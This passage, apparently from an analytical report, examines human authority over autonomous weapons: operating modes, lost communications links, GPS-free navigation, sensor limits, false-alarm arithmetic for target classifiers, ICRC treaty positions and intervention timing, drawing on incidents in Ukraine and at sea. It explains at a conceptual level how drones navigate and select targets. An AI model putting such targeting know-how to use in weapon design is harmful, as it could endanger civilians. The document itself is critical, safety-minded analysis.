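Who controls a function may change after launch, most plainly when an operator switches modes. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive in 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that crews normally control the Phalanx directly, and that an operator turns on the automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can handle. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems also have automatic modes, and Work notes that both can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly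 aircraft are nearby.

An assessor should ask who may switch the weapon between modes, whether the machine can ever switch by itself, whether the display leaves any doubt about the current mode, and whether approvals from the old mode carry over into the new one. The changeover also needs its own tests. The US directive provides for extra testing of each new or revised operating state, and changes to the table of permitted moves between states may require retesting the whole system. Under the directive, labelling a system semi-autonomous does not exempt it from senior review if it has any autonomous mode.

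In pre-authorised self-defence, a commander decides beforehand which threats the weapon may fire on, and a sensor reading later triggers it. The directive waives its senior review for operator-supervised weapons that attack "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, to defend a base or a vessel against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. Human Rights Watch (2023) conceded that such an exception may be legitimate. The 2012 edition confined it to installations and platforms with people in them, but the 2023 edition also covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, which may have no crew aboard. The questions about limits are which readings trigger the weapon, over what area and for how long the permission applies, and who can withdraw it. Another question is whether "materiel" includes an aircraft with a pilot inside, since Horowitz lists aircraft among the threats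 that the Phalanx counters.

When a communications link fails, authority may pass to the machine at a moment nobody chose. If an unmanned platform lost communications, the 2012 directive barred its semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition has a broader rule, under which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator. Without a link it cannot obtain that input, so it must end the engagement.

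An assessor needs to know what each function does by default when the link is lost, because a default that is safe for engagement may be awkward for navigation. If the link does not return, a munition that circles while waiting for it will run out of fuel and come down somewhere with a live warhead. The assessor also needs to know how many seconds of silence count as a lost link, and whether an old approval becomes valid again when the link returns. Some designs avoid the problem by not requiring approval during the mission. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that use force under the oversight of a pilot flying with them. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander authorises, before the mission, to fire on enemy bombers. Authority over engagement would then move from the pilot to the commander, and the aircraft could still fire if the link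 were lost.

Handover between operators is easy to overlook because the weapon stays in the same state. Suppose the loitering munition's first operator knows that a convoy of buses will cross the valley at noon. A second operator takes over at half past eleven with the same authority and the same recall button, but nobody mentions the buses. Handovers can also be sudden. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that a team leader may die. It also describes how Australian doctrine separates command, which carries responsibility and accountability, from the narrower authority of control. A new operator may therefore take over the controls while somebody else keeps command. An assessor should find out whether the new operator must confirm the transfer, what information comes with it, whether earlier approvals stand, and whether there is any moment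 when nobody can stop the weapon or two people can give it conflicting orders.

### The three weapons compared

Authority changes over time, so the table below shows each weapon at one moment. The gun is in automatic mode, the munition is searching after launch, and the drone is on its final run after the operator has marked a vehicle. The munition is assumed to have a radio link that can carry a recall order but not pictures.

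| Function | Ship's close-in gun | Loitering munition | Small attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Navigation** | Crew steer the ship | Machine chooses the route inside a boundary that people drew; operators may recall it | Machine steers; operator may take over while the link works |
| **Sensing** | Machine searches and tracks; crew may switch it off | Machine searches; operators can end the search only by recalling the weapon | Machine follows the marked vehicle; operator may watch while the link works |
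| **Classification** | Machine applies a fixed rule; crew may switch it off | Machine matches objects to a profile that people wrote; nobody reviews the match | Operator has already done it; machine does not check it again |
| **Engagement** | Veto: fires unless the crew stop it | Veto over the whole flight: strikes unless operators recall it | Consent, given at marking; then veto while the link works; then nobody |
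| **Accountability** | People only | People only | People only |

The gun's engagement cell appears to show weak human control, although few people object to the weapon. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* reports that most participants in the Geneva debate want human control to mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the final moment. The crew do have more control than that, because they decide earlier whether to turn on the automatic mode, but that decision does not appear in this column.

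The munition's operators also have a veto over engagement, but a much weaker one, because they receive no pictures and so cannot object to a particular strike. Their only command is recall, which ends navigation, sensing and engagement together. An operator with a vague worry must either give up the entire mission or let it run, which may well discourage operators from using recall at all.

Classification is the odd cell in the drone's column. The operator looked at the vehicle and judged it, which is what most critics of autonomous weapons ask for, but the drone only follows what the operator marked. If the link is lost and the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, no one can correct the classification, and the drone has no function that would detect the mistake. In the engagement cell, human authority changes from consent to veto to none within seconds.

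### Objections to the language of loops

Some critics would drop the phrase "human in the loop" altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that it has become a way of making systems sound safe, much as greenwashing makes products sound clean. The image of a loop suited early work on remote control, where Sheridan drew sensor readings flowing to a person and instructions flowing back to the machine. But in ordinary speech, people who are "kept in the loop" receive information and are not expected to act. The phrase therefore leaves unclear whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts until someone stops it. An article from ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, likewise objects that with weapons, being in the loop might mean only pressing a button to start an attack, or programming the weapon for its mission.

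Wilson and colleagues write mainly about decision software, which they say has no return path. A remotely flown drone has one, since it sends pictures to its operator and receives commands. The loitering munition in the table receives commands but sends no pictures back. Tracing both paths is a fair test of whether a loop exists, so the loop metaphor still has some use for an assessor who takes it literally.

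Horowitz wants to abandon the terms because they imply that a person continuously supervises each engagement, which is not true even of ordinary guided missiles. The US directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", although senior officials sometimes cite them as a requirement. Horowitz prefers the term "human judgment", meaning that an accountable person authorises force before the weapon is launched, and would rely on testing and review to keep bad weapons out of service. Work adds that compulsory real-time supervision might lead commanders to return to unguided weapons, which harm more bystanders. This is a serious argument against requiring such supervision for every weapon. But a person authorises the use of the ship's gun, the munition and the drone alike, so we still need a record of who may stop each of them.

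Hepworth and colleagues object to the word "control" as well, because they think it assumes that people will micro-manage machines. They prefer "command", on the model of officers who set a mission's purpose and limits and trust their subordinates to use initiative. The analogy is imperfect because that trust depends on subordinates who understand the purpose and can answer for what they do. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles involved.

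Terms like "in the loop" do the least harm when they refer to one clearly identified decision. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, and even Horowitz thinks this arguably makes sense. For other weapons, the label should be accompanied by the function it covers, when it applies and what happens by default. A label such as "on the loop for engagement, by veto, while the link lasts" is clumsy, but an assessor can see from it what to check.

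## How navigation, sensing and classification shape an attack

Before a weapon engages, navigation supplies a position, sensing an image or signal, and classification a label such as "armoured vehicle". If any of these is wrong, even an operator with full authority over engagement may approve the wrong strike in good faith.

### Navigation without satellite signals

Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war can already take off, work out where they are and fly to the area of attack without a pilot, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). Navigation software uses measurements to estimate the weapon's position and steer it along its route. GPS and other satellite systems provide the most convenient measurements, but an enemy can drown out their signals (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Russia has shut down GPS over the front and its own western territory, the newspaper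 reports, so Ukraine's long-range drones need another way to find their position.

The main alternative is to compare the ground below with a stored picture of it. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports the defence ministry's account of how this works. Crews load high-resolution satellite images before the flight. A camera then films roads, rivers and the contours of the land, and software matches the footage to a place in the stored images. The American company Vermeer sells a one-pound, two-camera device that does this using three-dimensional maps. It neither sends nor receives a signal, so there is nothing to jam.

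The Bumblebee, an attack drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, uses visual inertial odometry. This method measures the drone's movements with successive camera images and motion sensors, then adds them up.

Both methods can go wrong. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* points out that snow can confuse software not trained on winter landscapes. Odometry accumulates small errors, so the estimated position drifts further from the true one as the flight goes on.

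People control navigation mainly by setting geographic limits. They draw a boundary on a map, and the software compares the weapon's estimated position with the boundary and turns the weapon back at the edge. They can also mark exclusion zones inside the boundary, such as a village. Geographic limits are valuable because they don't depend on the weapon's ability to recognise anything. If no civilians are inside the boundary, a poor classifier poses little risk to civilians.

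However, the limit is only as accurate as the position estimate. If drift is one per cent of the distance flown, then after 30 kilometres without a correction the munition may be 300 metres outside the boundary while its software places it inside. Operators can allow for this by drawing the boundary 300 metres further in, but they need to know the error first, and a longer flight needs a wider margin.

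A boundary for the aircraft also does not limit where its target can be. Some drones in Ukraine can lock on to objects two kilometres away, so a munition just inside the line could dive on a vehicle well beyond it. To prevent that, the software has to calculate the target's position and check it against the boundary before the munition attacks. An assessor should ask whether the limit applies to the aircraft's position or the target's, and what the weapon does when it can no longer estimate its own position reliably.

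### Machine guidance over the last stretch

In Ukraine, machines most often take over navigation in the final approach, where jamming is usually worst. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a module called Underdog that other manufacturers' drones can carry. As with the small attack drone, the pilot marks a target, which appears enlarged in a corner of the screen, and software steers the drone into it. This is called pixel lock. Early modules could do this from 400 metres away, and the summer 2025 version could do it from 2,000 metres.

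The New York Times watched a test in which an unarmed drone chased a car along farm roads for half an hour, and the driver could not escape it. The pilot took back control just before each impact. The test was easy, with daylight, a single car, and no traffic, trees or power lines in the way. In a real attack near the occupied village of Borysivka, jamming stopped two ordinary drones. A Bumblebee then lost its radio link during its dive but still hit the warehouse its crew had chosen.

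The most widely cited hit rates come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and based on dozens of interviews. It puts the success rate at about 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation and 10 to 20 per cent without it. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee similarly claims direct hits in over 70 per cent of attacks. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent, but a rise from 10 per cent would be at least sevenfold. The figures are therefore best treated as rough evidence of a large improvement.

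Technicians who work with these drones told The New York Times that the drones tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The two claims are compatible because a good pilot may aim better while the radio link holds, but the drone can finish the attack after the link fails, and failed links account for many of the misses. CSIS adds that precision is not very high, because Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point. That may be precise enough for attacking a lorry in an empty field, but not one parked outside a clinic. A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the target was lawful, because it covers only what happens after somebody or something has chosen the target.

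Ukraine's use of AI-enhanced drones has grown quickly. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 of them, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. At the end of that year, drones under full human control were still far more common. According to Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, short-range drones were the first to receive AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025, and fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026. One such drone is the Hornet, which can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to a defence source cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000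 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*.

People still choose the target for most of these weapons. CSIS found in 2025 that engagement decisions remained with people. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the developers of Russia's Tyuvik drones as saying that the drones strike by themselves only after operators have determined the targets. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

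The exceptions are becoming harder to dismiss. In 2025 the Bumblebee needed a person to designate its target. By March 2026, soldiers quoted in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) said that it could pick out a target from a database and work with or without a pilot. A person may still have chosen the target when the drone works without a pilot, but an assessor cannot rely on last year's description of a drone whose makers update its software.

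### When a navigation error changes the target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not count navigation among the critical functions, although navigation can cause harm. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also leaves out locking on to a target that people have already defined.

Suppose a commander has studied one valley, found no civilian traffic and approved an attack on vehicles there. Snow then disrupts the loitering munition's terrain matching, and it searches the next valley instead. Its sensors and classifier may still work correctly and find a vehicle that fits the target profile. But nobody has checked whether civilians use the road there, so the judgement that made the attack lawful does not apply to that valley.

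The danger is greatest when the boundary alone determines who dies. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a Ukrainian test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes the industry figure behind the report as saying that the drones had no link or video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is accurate, the area took the place of a target profile, so an error of a few hundred metres could have killed people nobody meant to attack, and the weapon had no later step that might have spared them.

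Software that recognises targets can also make up for poor navigation, which shifts part of the choice of target from people to the machine. The Ukrainian company X-Drone trains long-range drones to look for targets such as oil tanks once they reach the area. Its founder said that a drone may fly 500 kilometres and waste the mission by narrowly missing, whereas one trained on oil tanks hits. The crew only has to get the drone near the right place, and the software selects which tank it strikes.

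A Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian officials and drone experts found that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone carried stored terrain images and had no antenna. According to The Insider, it failed to steer round a building near the station and exploded close by. A geographic limit would not have prevented the deaths, because the drone crashed near the place its operators had picked. A different approach path might have prevented them, and a decision not to attack a petrol station in a city would have.

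### What sensors can and cannot show

A sensor turns heat, light, movement, sound or radio waves into data. The type of sensor determines what the weapon can react to and, if the supervisor has no other source of information, what the supervisor can find out. The ship's gun uses radar, which gives an object's position, speed and heading. That is enough to single out a missile, but it does not show who is aboard an aircraft. A weapon that homes in on radar transmissions detects that a transmitter is on, but it does not detect the people standing next to it. Thermal cameras work at night but show heat instead of colour, so a painted red cross may not appear.

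Distance matters as much as the type of sensor. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels in size. If a camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 640 metres of ground at a distance of one kilometre, a lorry six metres long takes up 12 pixels and a person half a metre wide takes up one. At 250 metres, the lorry takes up 48 pixels and the person four. A weapon may therefore be able to detect a lorry long before anyone could tell from the image whether the people beside it have their hands up. CSIS reports that automatic recognition in combat now works at about one kilometre on average, up from 300 metres. The longer range helps the attacker, but unless the camera improves too, it also means committing to a target on the basis of a poorer image.

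Expendable drones are built on small budgets, which limits their sensors. The first Bumblebees had no night cameras and could fly only by day. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that automatic target recognition deteriorated rapidly in poor weather and cluttered surroundings, and in 2025 CSIS still listed harsh weather among the causes of sensor malfunctions.

An enemy can deliberately degrade sensing with camouflage, which hides real targets, and decoys, which draw attacks onto false ones. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases, the Russians repainted aircraft and put tyres on them so that they would no longer match a drone's stored images, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War. CSIS says AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also lists camouflaged targets among those the technology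 has trouble tracking. Both may be true at different times, since each new disguise works until developers retrain the software on it.

Jamming affects the supervisor more than the weapon. A camera on the drone keeps working when the radio link fails, but its pictures no longer reach anyone. At Borysivka the crew saw the impact only because a second drone was filming. A second aircraft with its own link is therefore a useful safeguard, although it does not let the supervisor command the weapon.

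Even a perfect image may not show what makes something a target. The Bumblebee's camera showed the outside of a warehouse, and the evidence that enemy soldiers were inside came from an earlier surveillance flight. The crew could combine the two sources, but a weapon choosing its own targets with the same camera would have had only the image of the exterior. After the strike, it was unclear whether the attack had harmed anyone.

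People therefore control sensing mainly by choosing the sensor and the conditions for its use. The ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon's sensors measure things and whether darkness, weather or enemy deception would affect them. It considers using the weapon without that understanding to be blind firing. A commander could, for example, limit the loitering munition to daylight and clear weather, and require it to be within 250 metres of an object before classifying it.

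### Target profiles and lawful targets

Classification software compares the sensor's data with a target profile and produces a label, often with a score for how well the object fits. If the score passes a threshold, the weapon treats the object as a target. Engineers may write the profile as a rule about speed and heading, as for the ship's gun, or they may train a neural network on thousands of images so that it derives its own rule. Nobody can read the network's rule as a list of conditions, so people have to test the network to find out what it responds to.

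The software may miss an object that fits the profile or flag one that does not. People can adjust the threshold for flagging an object, and a stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

A correct match can still be an unlawful target, so the ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from those that become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, such as a bus while it is carrying soldiers. An army may also fight from utility trucks of the same shape as those civilians use to flee. A profile of the truck fits all of them because they differ in who is using them and why, and the camera may not show either.

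The gap is even wider for people, because combatants who surrender or are defenceless through wounds or sickness are protected from attack, and this can change within seconds. The ICRC compares a soldier who is laying down a weapon to surrender with one who is about to shoulder it and fire. The two movements may produce very similar sensor data. A white flag is also ambiguous, since Belgium and France take it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help.

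Developers could add some of these signs to a profile. A network might learn to recognise raised hands, and holding fire in response would save some lives. But there is no fixed list of such signs, and the weapon would still attack a surrendering soldier whose gesture it had not learned.

Sometimes the target profile itself is wrong. The Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained to recognise propane tanks at petrol stations. If it had flown round the building and struck one, it would have classified the tank correctly by the standard of its training but still hit an object that the law presumes to be civilian. The people who chose propane tanks as the target would have made the decisive error, long before launch. An assessor should therefore read or test the profile before asking how accurately the weapon applies it.

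### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier can score very well in tests and still raise more false alarms than correct ones. For example, the loitering munition might pass over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military vehicles. If its software detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other objects, it will raise 19 correct alarms and about 29 false ones.

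The munition correctly detects 19 of the 20 military vehicles, but it also flags 3 per cent of the other 980 objects, which is about 29 false alarms. So 19 of some 48 alarms are right, or 39 per cent. If the munition encounters the objects in random order and dives on the first one it flags, it will hit something other than a military vehicle about six times in ten.

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

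Here *p* is the proportion of objects that are real targets, *d* is the proportion of those that the software detects, and *f* is the proportion of other objects that it wrongly flags. When real targets are rare, *f* applies to many more objects than *d*. In this example, perfect detection would therefore raise the share of alarms that are right only from 39 to 40 per cent. For 95 per cent of the alarms to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand of the objects that are not targets.

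The next table changes the setting. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Military vehicles per 1,000 objects | Detected | Wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 95% | 3% | 19 | 29 | 39% |
| Busy road near a town | 2 | 95% | 3% | 2 | 30 | 6% |
| Area with few civilian objects | 500 | 95% | 3% | 475 | 15 | 97% |
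| Snow or smoke | 20 | 60% | 6% | 12 | 59 | 17% |
| Stricter threshold | 20 | 70% | 0.5% | 14 | 5 | 74% |

The same software is right 97 per cent of the time in one place and 6 per cent in another. A manufacturer who quotes only the detection rate and the false-alarm rate omits the figure that varies most, which is the proportion of objects in the area that are real targets. The commander can influence that proportion by choosing the area. The ship's gun causes so little concern partly because almost nothing except a missile flies fast and straight at a ship over open sea.

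A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the munition then misses six of the 20 vehicles instead of one, which soldiers under attack from those vehicles may find hard to accept. Requiring a second sensor to agree with the first would produce 18 true alarms and about one false one, if both sensors had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently. However, their errors may well coincide. A tractor under a tarpaulin could resemble an armoured vehicle in both a daylight and a thermal image, and the munition would then attack it despite the second sensor.

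The calculation also counts every military vehicle as a lawful target. If two of the 19 detected vehicles were military ambulances, which the law protects, only 17 of the 48 alarms (35 per cent) would be for vehicles the munition might lawfully attack.

The law sets no permitted percentage of false alarms. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. A commander who had seen the figures for the busy road would find it very hard to claim that the false alarms were unexpected. Having a person check each alarm before the weapon attacks might prevent many of the errors, provided the check is genuine.

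Evidence from the field is thin, and most of it comes from vendors. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. In a demonstration, the scores reached 90 per cent for some vehicles in the foreground and were lower for those further away. These scores measure how well an image fits what the model has learned, not how often the model raises false alarms. The model may misidentify an object of a kind missing from its training data and still give it a high score.

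Users are less enthusiastic. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. A pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on vehicles on uneven ground. Hipp expects the next version of Lancelot's model to match the best pilots, which is quite possible given how fast the technology is improving.

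These complaints concern misses, which an attacking force notices because its targets survive. False alarms are easier to overlook, because a drone that destroys a farmer's lorry may leave no picture and nobody on the attacking side may go to look. Neither the hit rates nor the certainty scores can be converted into the share of alarms that are right. To measure this share, an armed force would have to test the weapon on a realistic mixture of military and civilian objects, in the kind of place where it meant to use the weapon. The share matters more as the number of weapons grows. If a force used 10,000 munitions that chose their own targets, an error in 1% of attacks would mean 100 wrong strikes.

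### Weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature. The wording it proposed to the Geneva talks in August 2026 would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents people. The draft before the delegations contained neither the ban nor the restriction, and the ICRC complained about this.

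The ICRC's central reason is that a target's legal status must stay the same between activation and strike, since the user can judge it only before activation. A tank will generally still be a military objective three hours later, but by then a soldier may have surrendered, or a civilian who was taking part in the fighting may have stopped. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

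Scale is a further concern because the law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm of drones that fails to recognise a surrender could strike a whole group of protected soldiers who had already given up, whereas a single drone with the same defect may kill one. The ICRC also fears that police forces would acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. It fears too that armed groups or criminals would obtain and misuse them. As a precedent, it cites anti-personnel mines, which a person's presence also sets off and which states banned after experience had shown their indiscriminate effects.

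The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people is not clear-cut, because a munition aimed at tanks also kills the people inside them, and a tank crew may try to surrender. The ICRC claims only that attacks on objects such as tanks carry a lower risk of hitting something protected. This is convincing because the weapon needs to recognise far less about a tank than about a person, but it does not solve the problem of the crew.

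Supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with the weapons armies already use. Kramer summarises the case of some experts who think future weapons should be required to have AI, because a weapon that can assess a target before striking, however imperfectly, is safer than a bomb or shell that just falls. This argument is persuasive where the alternative is an artillery barrage. A drone that looks for soldiers in a trench may well spare a family in the house behind it that a stray shell would hit. Ukrainians who build these weapons add that their country is short of soldiers and that Russia hunts its drone pilots, so keeping a pilot in every attack also leads to deaths.

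A human pilot does not guarantee mercy either. Speaking to The New York Times, a Ukrainian platoon commander who used to be a doctor described killing Russian soldiers as killing "larger bugs".

But in Ukraine the alternative to a drone that hunts people by itself is often a piloted drone, and autonomy compares much less favourably with that. A pilot with a working video link can see a soldier drop a rifle, and can break off the attack or follow the soldier to captivity. The comparison with shells is also incomplete, because gunners normally fire at a place and time somebody has chosen, whereas an autonomous drone may search for hours after the last human judgement. The case for using autonomy against people is therefore strongest in a short attack on a position with no civilians nearby, but even there the problem of how to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering has no good solution.

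Classifiers that made fewer errors would weaken some of the ICRC's objections, but not the objection of Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of Stop Killer Robots. Asaro thinks computer programs that apply rules to patterns of sensor data should not determine people's fates at all.

The ICRC hoped to secure a ban on autonomous weapons that target people before anyone had developed them, but it may already be too late. Besides the reported test near Chasiv Yar, X-Drone's founder says the company has quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a person in the loop. Remote pilots can abort an attack that the software has selected, but if communications fail, the drones could keep seeking and attacking targets without supervision.

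## Engagement: how much time a person has to intervene

A remote pilot may have the authority to abort an attack and a working link, but still run out of time. The intervention window is the time between the first cue and the point of no return. The first cue is the earliest sign of trouble that a supervisor could act on, and the point of no return is the last moment at which a command to stop can still prevent the harm.

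### The steps a stop has to go through

Several things have to happen within the window. The cue must reach the supervisor's screen, which takes a moment (the signal delay). The supervisor must notice it, understand what it means and decide to stop the attack. The command must then travel to the weapon and take effect. A stop will work only if:

intervention window > signal delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + transmitting + taking effect

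The time a weapon takes to respond to a stop command can count as a step in this sum or as a reason to set the point of no return earlier, but not both. Here it counts as a step in the sum, so the window for intervening ends at the last moment when a completed stop would still prevent the harm.

Suppose the loitering munition's link now carries pictures as well as commands. The munition selects a vehicle 1,200 metres away, alerts its operator and dives at 60 metres per second, so the operator has 20 seconds to intervene. The picture shows that the vehicle is an ambulance. All the figures are invented.

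| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds since the dive began | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the operator | 1 | 1 | 1,140 m |
| Operator notices | 3 | 4 | 960 m |
| Operator understands and decides | 8 | 12 | 480 m |
| Command reaches the munition | 1 | 13 | 420 m |
| Munition breaks off the dive | 3 | 16 | 240 m |

The operator saves the ambulance with four seconds to spare. The operator spends most of the response time thinking, so a faster radio would gain two seconds at most. If the munition flew at 75 metres per second, the dive would last 16 seconds and leave no margin. Above that speed, this operator couldn't stop it in time.

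Four seconds is also less than it seems if the figures are averages. An operator who usually decides in eight seconds may need 13 when the picture is unclear, which is when a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed. An assessor should therefore use slow times rather than typical ones, and measure them under pressure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots, recommends testing how long people take to step in under realistic workloads and communications, and having a machine show how much response time remains when it hands over control. With a countdown on the munition's display, the operator could see whether there is time for a closer look.

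Suppose a second munition alerts the same operator at the same moment. The operator is busy with the first until second 12, then takes three seconds to notice the other alert and eight to decide. Transmission takes one second and the command takes three more to take effect, so the stop is complete at second 27, but the second munition hit its target at second 20. Even if the operator had noticed both alerts together, the stop would have come at second 24.

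Neither weapon has malfunctioned and the operator hasn't been slow. A second operator would solve the problem. So would a single command that breaks off both dives while the operator looks at the pictures. That command would also interrupt lawful attacks, and the delay might harm troops under fire from one of the targets. But a munition with enough fuel can climb and attack again, so a pause usually does less harm than a wrong strike.

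### When the first cue comes late

On 12 April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica, in southern Serbia, as a passenger train was crossing it. At least 12 civilians reportedly died. ICRC's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* reproduces the explanation of NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, that the pilot launched from several miles away and saw the train with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb.

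A committee at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined the footage and put the time available to react at less than seven or eight seconds, according to training material by Giugni (2024). Of the two figures, one probably measures how long the pilot had been aware of the train and the other how long it had been visible. An assessor should count from when the sign became visible, because counting from when somebody noticed it would leave out the time spent noticing. Even eight seconds is less than the 11 that the munition's operator spends noticing, understanding and deciding. The committee also pointed out that the pilot was probably doing several other things at once.

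People can also receive a cue in time to intervene and not act on it. During a NATO exercise in 1992, sailors on the USS *Saratoga* thought a drill was real and fired two missiles. According to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, the operator at the controls announced that the missiles were about to launch, and fired only after a colleague had acknowledged this. Nobody used this chance to stop the launch, and when the colleague then reported the firing, the reply was "What do you mean, birds away?!"

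Sometimes the person who sees the danger is not the person who can stop it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets within about a minute, hitting one. The US Navy uses the word "Bittersweet" to warn of suspected friendly fire, but Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the disaster coming too late to use it. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the ship came when a legal officer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming missile. Soon afterwards, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

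People fired the missiles in both naval cases, so these were not failures of autonomy. But the same steps apply to an autonomous weapon, and the *Gettysburg* case adds the easily forgotten step of communicating with the operator. If an analyst spots the ambulance and has to telephone the operator, the time needed to intervene includes the call.

### How little time close-in defence allows

A person has much less time to intervene with the ship's gun than with the munition. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile in the Red Sea. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) confirmed that distance. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, former navy captain Carl Schuster estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour. On that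 estimate, the gun fired for two or three seconds and destroyed the missile about four seconds before it would have hit.

At that speed, a missile covers nearly three kilometres in the 11 seconds that the munition's operator needs to notice, understand and decide. A sailor who began this process when the missile was a mile away would not finish before it hit.

Other defensive weapons are even faster. Boulanin and Verbruggen give six seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, a British air-defence missile. The systems that protect armoured vehicles against rockets work in fractions of a second. One that reacts in 300 milliseconds can intercept a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, whereas one that reacts in half a millisecond can intercept a missile launched from within 10 metres. The crew can switch the system off, but nobody has time to authorise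 or supervise a particular shot.

People have more time to intervene when a missile is engaged farther away. In a CBS interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the captain of the destroyer USS *Mason* said that the crew could see ballistic missiles one to two minutes before they arrived. That left the captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. This is little time, but enough for a trained officer to give or refuse consent, which the last-ditch gun does not allow. A navy that wants people to make these decisions therefore has a better chance if it detects missiles early and engages them far from the ship.

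### How many machines one person can supervise

The problem of the second munition gets worse as one operator takes on more weapons. Researchers call the number of robots a person can handle at once "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the usual formula:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it each time it needs attention. If a munition can search unattended for 55 seconds and each check takes five seconds, one operator can look after (55 + 5) / 5 = 12 munitions.

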